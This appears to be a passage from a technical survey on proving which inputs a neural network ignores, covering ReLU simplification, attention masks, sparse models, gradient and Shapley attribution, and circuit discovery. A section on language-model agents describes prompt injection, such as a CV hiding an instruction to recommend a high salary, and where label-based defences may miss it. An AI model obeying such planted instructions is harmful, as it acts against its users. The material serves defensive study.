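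Some ReLUs change sign but still don't affect the output, because later layers cancel their effect. To find these, Lahav and Katz duplicate the part of the network that follows the unit and replace the ReLU with a linear function in one copy. They use the solver to search for an input on which the two copies give different outputs. If none exists, the replacement doesn't change the network's output. They can instead search for an input on which the copies' decisions differ, which permits more removals but guarantees only that the decision stays the same. Another option is to replace a ReLU with its closest linear approximation and keep a running bound on the error.

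Lahav and Katz also use random tests, running 100,000 simulations to find neurons that are clearly needed and exclude them from the candidates for removal. If the simulations miss a needed neuron, the only consequence is a wasted solver query, whereas a gap in NNSlicer's profiling data can make it miss a real influence.

Lahav and Katz evaluated the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Over the whole input domain, the method could remove only 4.2 per cent of the neurons without changing the outputs. They then cut the domain into 32,768 boxes (which is what they mean by "slicing") and simplified a copy of the network for each box. In a random sample of 50 boxes, they removed 82.5 per cent of the neurons on average. Most of these were ReLUs whose input never changed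 sign within the box. For the remaining 12.3 percentage points, they proved only that the network's choice of answer stayed the same. They kept 7.2 per cent of the neurons because the solver ran out of time.

Lahav and Katz aimed to shrink networks, not to prove things about inputs, but a proven simplification can also turn a false alarm into a correct slice. In Network B, if s never exceeds 0.9, the ReLU is always off. Removing it removes the only path from s, so the walk on the simplified network returns only a. In Network A, suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then a + s and s are never negative, so two of the ReLUs copy their inputs and the other two output zero. After folding, the connection from s to the output has weight 1 − 1 = 0 and is removed.

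If the inputs of Network A range from −1 to 1, this works only in some boxes. Where a box crosses the line a + s = 0, the inputs to two of the ReLUs still change sign, so s stays in the slice. A bigger obstacle is that trained weights hardly ever cancel exactly. A folded weight of 0.0003 would keep s in the slice for that box, but it would also limit the effect of s on the output to 0.0003 times the range of s.

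### Wiring that rules an input out

A designer can avoid these difficulties by building a network with no path from the forbidden input to the output. The simplest way is to leave that input out. The network then satisfies non-interference for that input whatever its weights are, so retraining cannot break the guarantee. However, other inputs may still carry much of the same information.

Sometimes the system needs the forbidden input for another purpose. A bank might use an applicant's age to check identity but not to decide on credit. It can build one module that reads age and produces the identity result, and another that reads the permitted inputs and produces the credit score. The slice on the credit score then omits age, provided the modules share nothing that depends on age. A shared first layer would reconnect them, as would a normalisation step that divides both modules' values by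 one average.

Convolutional networks, widely used for images, have local connections. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters, each unit reads a patch three units wide in the layer below. The patch of the image that a unit depends on, called its receptive field, grows two pixels wider with each such layer, so after L layers it is 2L + 1 pixels wide. After five layers it is 11 × 11, or 121 pixels. Pixels outside the receptive field provably cannot affect the unit. Most image classifiers lose this guarantee at the end because they average over all positions or apply a dense layer, which connects every pixel to every score. The guarantee holds in networks that give a separate answer for each location, provided that the receptive fields stay smaller than the image.

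### Following a masked token through the layers

Language models are usually transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector of numbers at the position of each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted average of information from other positions. In simplified notation, position t receives

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is what position i offers and the weights aₜᵢ add up to one. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns matching scores into positive shares. The rest of the layer handles each position separately. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, use this structure to prove, with a computer-checked proof, that a small change at one position has no first-order effect on another position unless a route of attention connects them.

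In an ordinary transformer such a route nearly always exists, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A mask can make a weight zero by setting the position's matching score to minus infinity before the softmax, which also keeps that position from affecting the other weights. Multiplying the weight by zero after the softmax isn't enough, because the masked token's score has already reduced the other weights.

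The most familiar mask prevents each position from reading later ones, which guarantees that a model's prediction at one point in a text does not depend on later tokens. Hiding an earlier token takes more care. Suppose the second token of a four-token prompt is forbidden and the model produces its answer at position 4. The table lists the positions whose vectors may depend on the forbidden token under each of two masks.

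| | Only position 4 may not read position 2 | Neither position 3 nor 4 may read position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| After layer 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |

With the weaker mask, position 3 reads the forbidden token in layer 1 and position 4 reads position 3 in layer 2, so the mask gives a guarantee only for a one-layer model. Blocking position 3 just in layer 1 delays the leak, since position 3 can read the token in layer 2 and pass it on in layer 3. The stronger mask prevents the leak for any number of layers, because no position other than 2 ever receives anything from the forbidden token. This is backward reachability again, with a copy of each position for every layer.

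Some models restrict attention to a sliding window, so each position attends only to itself and a fixed number of preceding positions. Information can still travel one window further in each layer. If the window reaches back three positions, information from a token nine positions before the answer needs three layers to reach it.

The strong mask has gaps too. It hides a passage's contents but not its length, because a longer passage shifts the position of every later token and most transformers use positions in their calculations. An attention mask also can't block information that travels between tokens by other routes. Xu and colleagues note that some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which carry information along the text by a different mechanism, so the mask would have to cover those layers as well.

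Xu and colleagues prove that, without a mask, treating very small attention weights as zero is unsafe, because a model's output can depend on a passage even when the attention weights on it are tiny. NNSlicer's threshold has the same flaw.

### Networks with very few connections

If dense connections make slices useless, another option is to train networks with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models of Python code this way at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to exactly zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

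They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they replaced as many nodes as possible with their average values while keeping the model good at the task. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit for closing strings needs only 12 nodes and nine connections.

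A structural walk must follow every connection that the circuit's components have, so the total is the more relevant figure for slicing. The four main components for closing strings have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine. Seven channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100, and six channels that count nested brackets have 283. Gao and colleagues left some redundant parts out of the bracket circuit, and these add another 1,217 connections. They were hopeful about tracing the string circuit from its wiring alone, but not the other two.

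These totals cover only one step of the walk, and a complete structural slice would be much larger. Training was designed to keep at least four non-zero weights for each neuron. If each step back multiplied the number of nodes by four without overlap, six steps would give 4,096 nodes, twice the width of most of the models. Before each block, the model also divides every channel at a position by a number computed from all the channels there. Another operation keeps only the largest quarter of the values, so whether one value survives depends on the rest. A dense table links the latest token directly to every output score. A sound slicer would have to follow all these dependences, so the slice of a typical output would probably contain nearly the whole model.

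The evidence for the small circuits is therefore experimental. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a node by its average is a weaker test than replacing it by any value it takes in practice, and in early trials the stronger test was much harder to pass. A designer who wanted structural guarantees could keep the sparse weights and remove the shared normalisation and the competition between values, but how well such a model would perform is unknown.

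Making a model of fixed size sparser also raises its prediction error. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights offsets some of that increase, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

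Work in 2026 has mostly studied sparse models rather than making them sparser. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters. They had a language model write the descriptions as small programs, then tested them on new text. The descriptions held up for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 per cent or less in two dense models. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description.

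*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a larger network of about 416 million parameters, in versions with 25 to 90 per cent of the weights set to zero. Even at 90 per cent, a unit with 2,048 possible input channels is still connected to about 205 of them on average. With ordinary overlap between units' inputs, following the connections would cover almost everything within two or three steps.

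Other models are sparse in their activity instead. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of a certain type can be active at a time. For most prompts tested, a few dozen neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, with a median of 12. But the connections are still dense, and the active neurons change with the input. These small circuits are closer to dynamic slices, because a neuron that is inactive on one prompt may determine the prediction on the next.

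### Labels around language-model agents

The same difficulty also arises in software that contains a language model. An agent is a program in which a model reads messages and documents and decides which tools to use, for example to send an email. Someone may hide instructions in a document so that the model will obey them, which is called prompt injection. Information-flow control tries to limit the damage by labeling data, for example marking a file as confidential or a web page as untrusted. When a program combines data, the result takes on the restrictions of every input, and the system blocks actions that those restrictions forbid.

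Dependence analysis can identify which inputs a result needs in ordinary code, but any token a language model reads may affect any token it writes, so the sound choice is to label each output as depending on everything the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. If one of the emails comes from an attacker, everything the model writes after reading it counts as untrusted, and the system can stop the model from sending anything to an outside address. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, still takes this conservative approach and gives a single label to everything that happens inside one command.

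However, labels accumulate, and eventually every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. A dense layer produces the same kind of false alarm on a smaller scale. Xu and colleagues measured how many of these labels are unnecessary in calls to language models from real open-source programs, and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the pieces of data inserted into prompts left no visible trace in the output.

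Several proposals try to remove unnecessary labels by estimating influence. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits of information about a passage appear in the output when the passage's numerical representation changes slightly. In their example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction and 27 to the employer's criteria. Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that the measure does not underestimate the flow, but only for small changes around one fixed prompt. Replacing one word with another is usually a large change, so a low score does not guarantee that a different CV would have produced the same recommendation.

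*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a tool called NeuroTaint to reconstruct flows after the agent has run. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92 per cent of the flows the tool reported were real, and it found 93.5 per cent of the real ones, missing about one in 15. That miss rate would be acceptable for an investigator looking for the cause of an incident, but not for a system that drops a label whenever the tool finds no flow.

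Xu and colleagues make the trade-off between missed flows and unnecessary labels most explicit. Their tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and the user sets the share of real flows it may miss. Set to 1 per cent, it missed about 1 per cent on new programs and removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels. This guarantee is an average over calls that resemble the calibration calls. Attackers deliberately choose unusual text, so the 1 per cent rate may not hold under attack, although no attack got past the policy in their own agent tests. Sightline also counts a flow as real only if the output visibly reflects the data, which is a looser standard than non-interference.

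A system can also relax labels soundly by controlling what the model reads. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), only trusted information reaches the step in which the model plans its actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps an agent's control flow separate from the outside data it handles. *SPA* (2026) makes the agent write its plan as a program and then checks the labels line by line, like a slicer. Each step takes the labels of the variables it uses and of any test that decides whether it runs, so the check covers both data dependence and control dependence. These systems can be precise because the plan is ordinary code with sparse dependences, even though a dense network wrote it.

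Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores restricted data in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name but not its contents, so it can pass an untrusted document to a tool without picking up the document's label. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in a standard set of agent tests. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same strict rules, or 16 per cent more with a stronger model. When a task requires reading the document, FIDES sends the contents to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. If the format allows only yes or no, an attacker who wrote the document may still choose the answer, but at most one bit reaches the planner each time.

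## Gradient attribution and the influences it misses

Derivatives can avoid the false alarm that connections raise in Network A. A derivative adds up the effects of s along all the routes to the output, and in Network A these effects sum to zero. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses derivatives to avoid false alarms of this kind in ordinary programs.

Their tool trains a neural network to imitate a program, then uses the network's derivatives to estimate which parts of the program's input affect which results. It detected 98.7 per cent of the flows in their tests, more than any of three tools that pass labels from variable to variable by fixed rules, and ran about 40 times faster than the next-fastest. Using derivatives raises fewer false alarms than following connections, but it misses some influences, which following connections never does.

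### Three scores built from derivatives

The simplest score for s at an input x is the gradient, ∂N/∂s evaluated at x. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value of s at x, giving s × ∂N/∂s. Both use the derivative at a single point.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a third score, integrated gradients, which uses a whole line of points. The line runs from a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent the absence of information, such as a black image, to the input x:

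IGₛ(x) = (s − s′) × ∫₀¹ ∂N/∂s (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average derivative along the line. In practice, software approximates it with a sum over some 20 to 300 points.

Integrated gradients is meant to fix a problem called saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x has raised the output above its baseline value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the line from the baseline, 0, to the input, 2, and multiplies the average by the change in x. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

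Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, and four of them matter here:

- Completeness: the scores of all the inputs add up to N(x) − N(x′).
- Sensitivity (a): if x and the baseline differ in one input only and the outputs differ, that input has a non-zero score. This follows from completeness.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: if the function does not depend on an input, that input's score is zero.
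- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function give the same scores.

Structural slices lack implementation invariance, meaning they can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, the slice of Network A contains s, but the slice of an equivalent network that just returns a does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that some attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, also lack this property.

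Sensitivity (b) guarantees that an input with no influence on the output gets a score of zero. A certificate needs the converse, that an input with a score of zero has no influence, and Sensitivity (b) doesn't guarantee this. It does imply that if an input's score is non-zero when computed exactly, the output depends on that input for at least some input values. An input's absence from a sound slice, by contrast, proves that it has no influence, but its presence there doesn't prove that it has any.

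Network B shows that the converse fails. At s = 0.5 its ReLU is off, so the derivative with respect to s is zero. Along the line from baseline 0, s stays below 0.9, so the derivative is zero throughout and so is the integral. Yet moving s to 1 raises the output by 1. The table compares the scores for s at three inputs, all with a = 0.2.

| Network and value of s | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero | Largest change from moving s within 0 to 1 |
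|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, s = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, s = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, s = 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have identical scores, although s never matters in one network and can matter a great deal in the other.

A different baseline would catch this case. From a baseline with s = 1, the score for s at 0.5 is −1. But any baseline can miss an influence in some network. Suppose a network outputs the sum of a and a triangular bump in s, which rises from 0 at s = 0.4 to 1 at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 0.6. On the line from s = 0 to s = 1, while a stays fixed, the positive and negative derivatives cancel and the score for s is zero. Completeness requires this because the outputs at the two ends are equal.

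An input can even score zero when resetting it to its baseline would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at 0. x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets zero. But resetting x₂ alone to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Software adds a smaller problem. ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the usual libraries return 0 there. For ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), which always equals s, they give a gradient of 0 at s = 0, when the true gradient is 1. For Network A with a > 0, they give 1 at s = 0, when the true gradient is 0. These cases come up because zero is the value of a black pixel or an absent feature.

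### From one point to the whole domain

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three ways in which a function can ignore an input. It ignores the input globally if changing that input never changes the output anywhere in the domain, locally if this holds in some neighbourhood of x, and pointwise if the derivative with respect to that input is zero at x. For smooth enough functions, each implies the next. Network B at s = 0.5 ignores s pointwise and locally but not globally. They measure an input's global relevance by the largest difference in output between two points that differ only in that input. This is also the smallest tolerance for which approximate non-interference holds.

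In a ReLU network, a gradient that is zero at one point usually stays zero for some distance around it. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) write the network as a program and follow the path that one input takes through its if-statements. Along that path, every output score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and their tool, DeepCheck, computes the coefficients. The coefficient of s is the gradient, so if it is zero, changing s cannot change the score as long as every ReLU stays on or off as before. Away from the kinks, where ReLUs switch on or off, a zero gradient therefore certifies that s does not affect the score within one region of the domain.

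The boundary of the region may still depend on s. At s = 0.5, Network B follows the path where s − 0.9 is negative and the output is y = a. That formula doesn't contain s, but the test that selects it does. A dynamic slice of an ordinary program can omit a test in the same way.

Decisions are harder to protect than scores, even inside one region. Gopinath and colleagues looked for small changes to an image of a handwritten 3 that would alter the network's answer without altering the path. Only one pixel could do this alone. They also tried all 741 pairs of the 39 highest-scoring pixels, and 93 worked. In 55 of these, neither pixel could change the answer by itself. If several pixels are forbidden inputs, checking each one separately would miss those 55 pairs.

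Zero gradients do prove non-interference if they hold everywhere. Suppose ∂N/∂s is zero throughout the domain, except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Fix a and take any two allowed values s₁ and s₂. Then

N(a, s₂) − N(a, s₁) = ∫ ∂N/∂s ds = 0,

where the integral runs from s₁ to s₂. This step is valid because a ReLU network is continuous and has only finitely many kinks along any finite line segment.

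The argument works only if every value between s₁ and s₂ is in the domain. Suppose the network is a + 5·ReLU(s − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(s − 0.6) and s is always at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The derivative with respect to s is zero everywhere inside the two ranges, but the output is a in the lower range and a + 1 in the upper one. A yes-or-no input coded as 0 and 1 is an extreme case of this. A connected domain isn't quite enough either, because a U-shaped domain is connected but contains two separate ranges of s for some values of a. A box-shaped domain, where each input has its own range, avoids the problem.

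The remaining obstacle is covering infinitely many points. Methods that put sound bounds on the derivative over a whole domain are designed to do this. Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, solve part of this problem by covering every point on a line. Their algorithm works through the network layer by layer and splits the line wherever the input of some ReLU crosses zero. The gradient is constant on each piece, so integrated gradients can be computed exactly as a finite sum. On three image classifiers, the usual approximation differed from this exact value by 24 to 45 per cent on average, even with the recommended number of sample points.

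Exact arithmetic doesn't help with Network B at s = 0.5, where the exact score is zero. But the same algorithm can give a guarantee if the line points in another direction. Suppose we hold an applicant's other details fixed and vary age across its whole range. If the gradient with respect to age is zero on every piece, that applicant would have received the same score at any age. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, so an auditor could check many applicants this way, though each proof would apply only to the applicant checked.

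### Whether a zero score is at least good evidence

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, an attribution score may be no better than a coin toss even as an indication of influence. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool based on game theory, both qualify.

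The setting is a test between two hypotheses about how the network responds to s within a distance δ of its current value, for example that the output is flat or that it rises. The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when it is true, each measured on the worst network that fits the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

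specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every possible rule. Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores already achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends outside the window around s, and that the class of networks is rich enough to continue either behaviour outside the window in a piecewise-linear way. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

A case with one input shows why. By completeness, the score at s = 0.5 from baseline 0 must equal f(0.5) − f(0). Compare the functions

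f₁(s) = 0 and f₂(s) = |s − 0.25| − 0.25.

f₁ and f₂ are both zero at s = 0 and at s = 0.5, so every complete method gives s a score of zero for both functions. Around s = 0.5, however, f₁ is flat and f₂ rises with slope 1. Adding a permitted input a to both outputs leaves the score for s unchanged, because the method is linear. The general proof likewise keeps the desired behaviour inside the window and changes the function outside it until the score takes any desired value.

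Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements in this theorem, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from its attributions. Other papers sometimes describe the theorem loosely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), for example, presents it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a different theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, which states that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

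Training might never produce the awkward functions used in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time to see how the network responded, then checked whether the attribution scores had predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

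Plain gradients escape the theorem because they don't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always answers the question correctly if the window is small enough, which fits with the region-sized certificate above. For larger windows they recommend simply running the network many times. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random queries within a distance δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change of at least ε with probability

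1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 queries give a 90 per cent chance of detection. Such querying provides much better evidence than an attribution score, but the chance of detection never reaches 100 per cent.

### Shapley values and formal relevance

SHAP computes Shapley values, which economists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Here the participants are the inputs. Let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in S keep their current values and the others vary. An input's score is the change in v when it joins S, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

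*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares these scores with a logical notion of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current prediction. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs.

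| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, fixing x₁ alone guarantees that the output is 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, v is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises v by 0.25, and fixing it after x₂ lowers v by 0.25, so the relevant input x₁ gets a score of 0. The irrelevant input x₂ gets a score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

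These two errors are not equally important for non-interference. The zero for x₁ is a missed influence by any standard, since changing x₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 1.5. The 0.25 for x₂ is a false alarm only for this case. When x₁ is 0, changing x₂ moves the output between −0.5 and 1.5, so an auditor asking whether x₂ can ever matter would be right to flag it.

Marques-Silva and Huang counted such errors in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 99.7 per cent of the functions, some irrelevant input had a non-zero score in at least one case. In 61.7 per cent, an irrelevant input had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. In 11.9 per cent, a relevant input scored exactly zero, which is the figure that matters to someone who uses zero scores to rule inputs out.

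Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous function with a bounded rate of change that has the same defect as the examples built from tables of 0s and 1s. This makes the defect more relevant to neural networks, which are also continuous. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves more generally that an irrelevant input can have the largest score.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it measures how much knowing an input's value changes the expected output. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) similarly treats axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as tests that every explanation must pass. This defence of the scores seems fair, but it gives up the claim that a score of zero means no influence.

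The meaning of a non-zero score also depends on how the other inputs vary. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional version of v, which draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones, from a conditional version, which preserves the correlations between them. Suppose the output equals a, and s always equals a in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. When both are 1, a scores 0.5 and s scores 0 under the interventional version. Both score 0.25 under the conditional version, because learning s reveals a. An input that the network ignores can therefore get a non-zero conditional score.

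Marques-Silva and Huang at first called Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the flaws to the choice of v, and the group now sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the table above, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. With this correction, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, so a zero proves that the input is irrelevant in that particular case. If an input were irrelevant in every case, the function would not depend on it at all.

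The difficulty is now deciding whether a set is sufficient, which is itself a hard verification problem for a complex network. For such networks, the nuSHAP tool checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. On images of handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. But a set that is sufficient for the sample may not be sufficient for other inputs, so the result is again unproven.

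### Gates and attention

Many networks contain gates, which multiply other values to control how much of them gets through. If y = g(s) × v, where v does not depend on s, then s affects y only through the gate. This resembles control dependence, except that a gate can scale a value as well as switch it on or off. An analysis that freezes the gate at its current value finds no influence of s on y, just as a thin slice omits the influence of branch conditions.

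Attention works this way too. Position t in a transformer receives oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, and a small change in the input changes this by

doₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ dvᵢ + Σᵢ vᵢ daₜᵢ.

The first sum covers changes in the values at the other positions, and the second covers changes in where the model attends. Suppose a model with input s attends to two positions with fixed values 0 and 1. The matching score is 0 for the first position and 10(s − 0.5) for the second. The output equals the attention on the second position, which is 0.007 when s = 0 and 0.993 when s = 1. Changing s from 0 to 1 therefore moves the output across almost its full range, but with attention frozen, the attribution to s is zero at every value of s.

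Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 froze attention in this way. They introduced attribution graphs, which trace a language model's answer to one prompt back through features (directions in the model's internal activity that people can often interpret). Holding attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The researchers acknowledged that, as a result, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another without showing why the model attended there, which is sometimes the interesting part of the computation.

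A follow-up from Anthropic in July 2025 addressed this by breaking down the matching scores. Before the softmax, a score is a dot product between a vector from the attending position and a vector from the position attended to, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. The largest terms help explain why the model attended where it did. This reveals the missing kind of influence, but only for the prompt being traced. A feature that is inactive on that prompt may redirect attention on another.

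### Attribution patching

Replacing components' values one at a time with values from another run takes a separate run for each component, which is slow for a large language model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives:

estimated change = (new value − old value) × ∂y/∂(component).

The method needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. It assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new value. In Network B, it estimates the effect of replacing s = 0.5 with s = 1 as 0.5 × 0 = 0, but the true effect is 1.

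In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these errors in language models and proposed an improved method, AtP*. They found two common causes of missed components, one of which is saturated attention. In the two-position example, the derivative at s = 1 is only about 0.066, so attribution patching predicts that moving s to 0 will lower the output by about 0.066. The output actually falls by 0.987, about 15 times as much. AtP* gets the right answer in this example because it recomputes the softmax with the replaced value instead of relying on the derivative.

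The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. Suppose the output is c − ReLU(c), with the second term computed in a later layer. At c = 1 the two derivatives cancel, so the estimated effect is zero, but replacing c with −1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. With the later layer blocked, the derivative is 1, so the average is no longer zero. If the two effects cancelled at every value of c, AtP* would wrongly flag the component, but replacing its value directly could then reveal the error.

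Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the chance that AtP* has still missed something. The method replaces randomly chosen groups of the remaining components together and uses the measured changes to estimate how large an overlooked effect could be. This statistical bound applies to the chosen prompts and replacement values. A researcher can use it to decide when to stop searching for components that matter on those prompts, but it cannot rule out a component that matters only on an untested prompt.

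## Ablation and circuit discovery as slicing by deletion

Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing a component's value. Activation patching makes the replacement and reruns the network, which avoids the errors introduced by the derivatives. Circuit discovery repeats this test thousands of times and discards every part whose replacement makes little difference, much as observation-based slicing deletes lines from a program.

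### Searching for a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. In one test case, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and assigns more probability to 18 and above than to lower numbers for the last two digits. ACDC needs prompts that produce this behaviour and matching corrupted prompts that don't. Here the first year in the corrupted prompts ends in 01, so almost any completion is a later year.

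ACDC also needs a graph of the network. Its nodes are the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, and the feed-forward blocks between them.

1. ACDC runs the corrupted prompts and stores every component's value.
2. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, trying the edges that lead into each node one at a time.
3. For each edge, it substitutes the stored value, runs the original prompts and compares the predictions with those of the intact network. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
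4. If the average divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the substitution in place. Otherwise it restores the edge.

The remaining edges form the circuit. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

| | Observation-based slicing | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of deletion | a few adjacent lines | one edge between components |
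| How it deletes | removes the lines and rebuilds | substitutes a value from a corrupted prompt |
| Test suite | the program's tests | the prompts |
| Criterion | the values of a variable | the predicted probabilities |
| Condition for deleting | every value stays equal | the average divergence rises by less than τ |
| When it stops | when no further deletion works | after one pass |

Both methods test each deletion with the earlier ones already in place, so neither repeats the mistake of critical slicing. But ACDC's condition is weaker even on its own prompts. Its threshold limits how much divergence each deletion can add, but not the total. With τ at 0.001, the 31,932 deletions on the year task could in principle add up to a divergence of almost 32. Averaging over prompts also hides rare changes, because a change on one prompt in a set of 1,000 adds only a thousandth of its size to the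 average.

A deleted component, unlike a deleted line of code, still has to pass on some number. Zero is the simplest choice, but the component may never output zero in practice. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from other prompts, although the best choice varies. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did badly with values from other prompts. The results also depend on how a deletion's effect is measured. Conmy and colleagues tested this on the task of choosing between two names. When ACDC tracked the gap between the two names' scores, it missed the heads that lower the right name's score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

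### Components that hide each other's influence

Suppose y = max(p, q), where p and q both equal s and s lies between 0 and 1. Setting either one to zero leaves y = s, because the other still equals s. Someone who ablates p and q one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although y is a copy of s.

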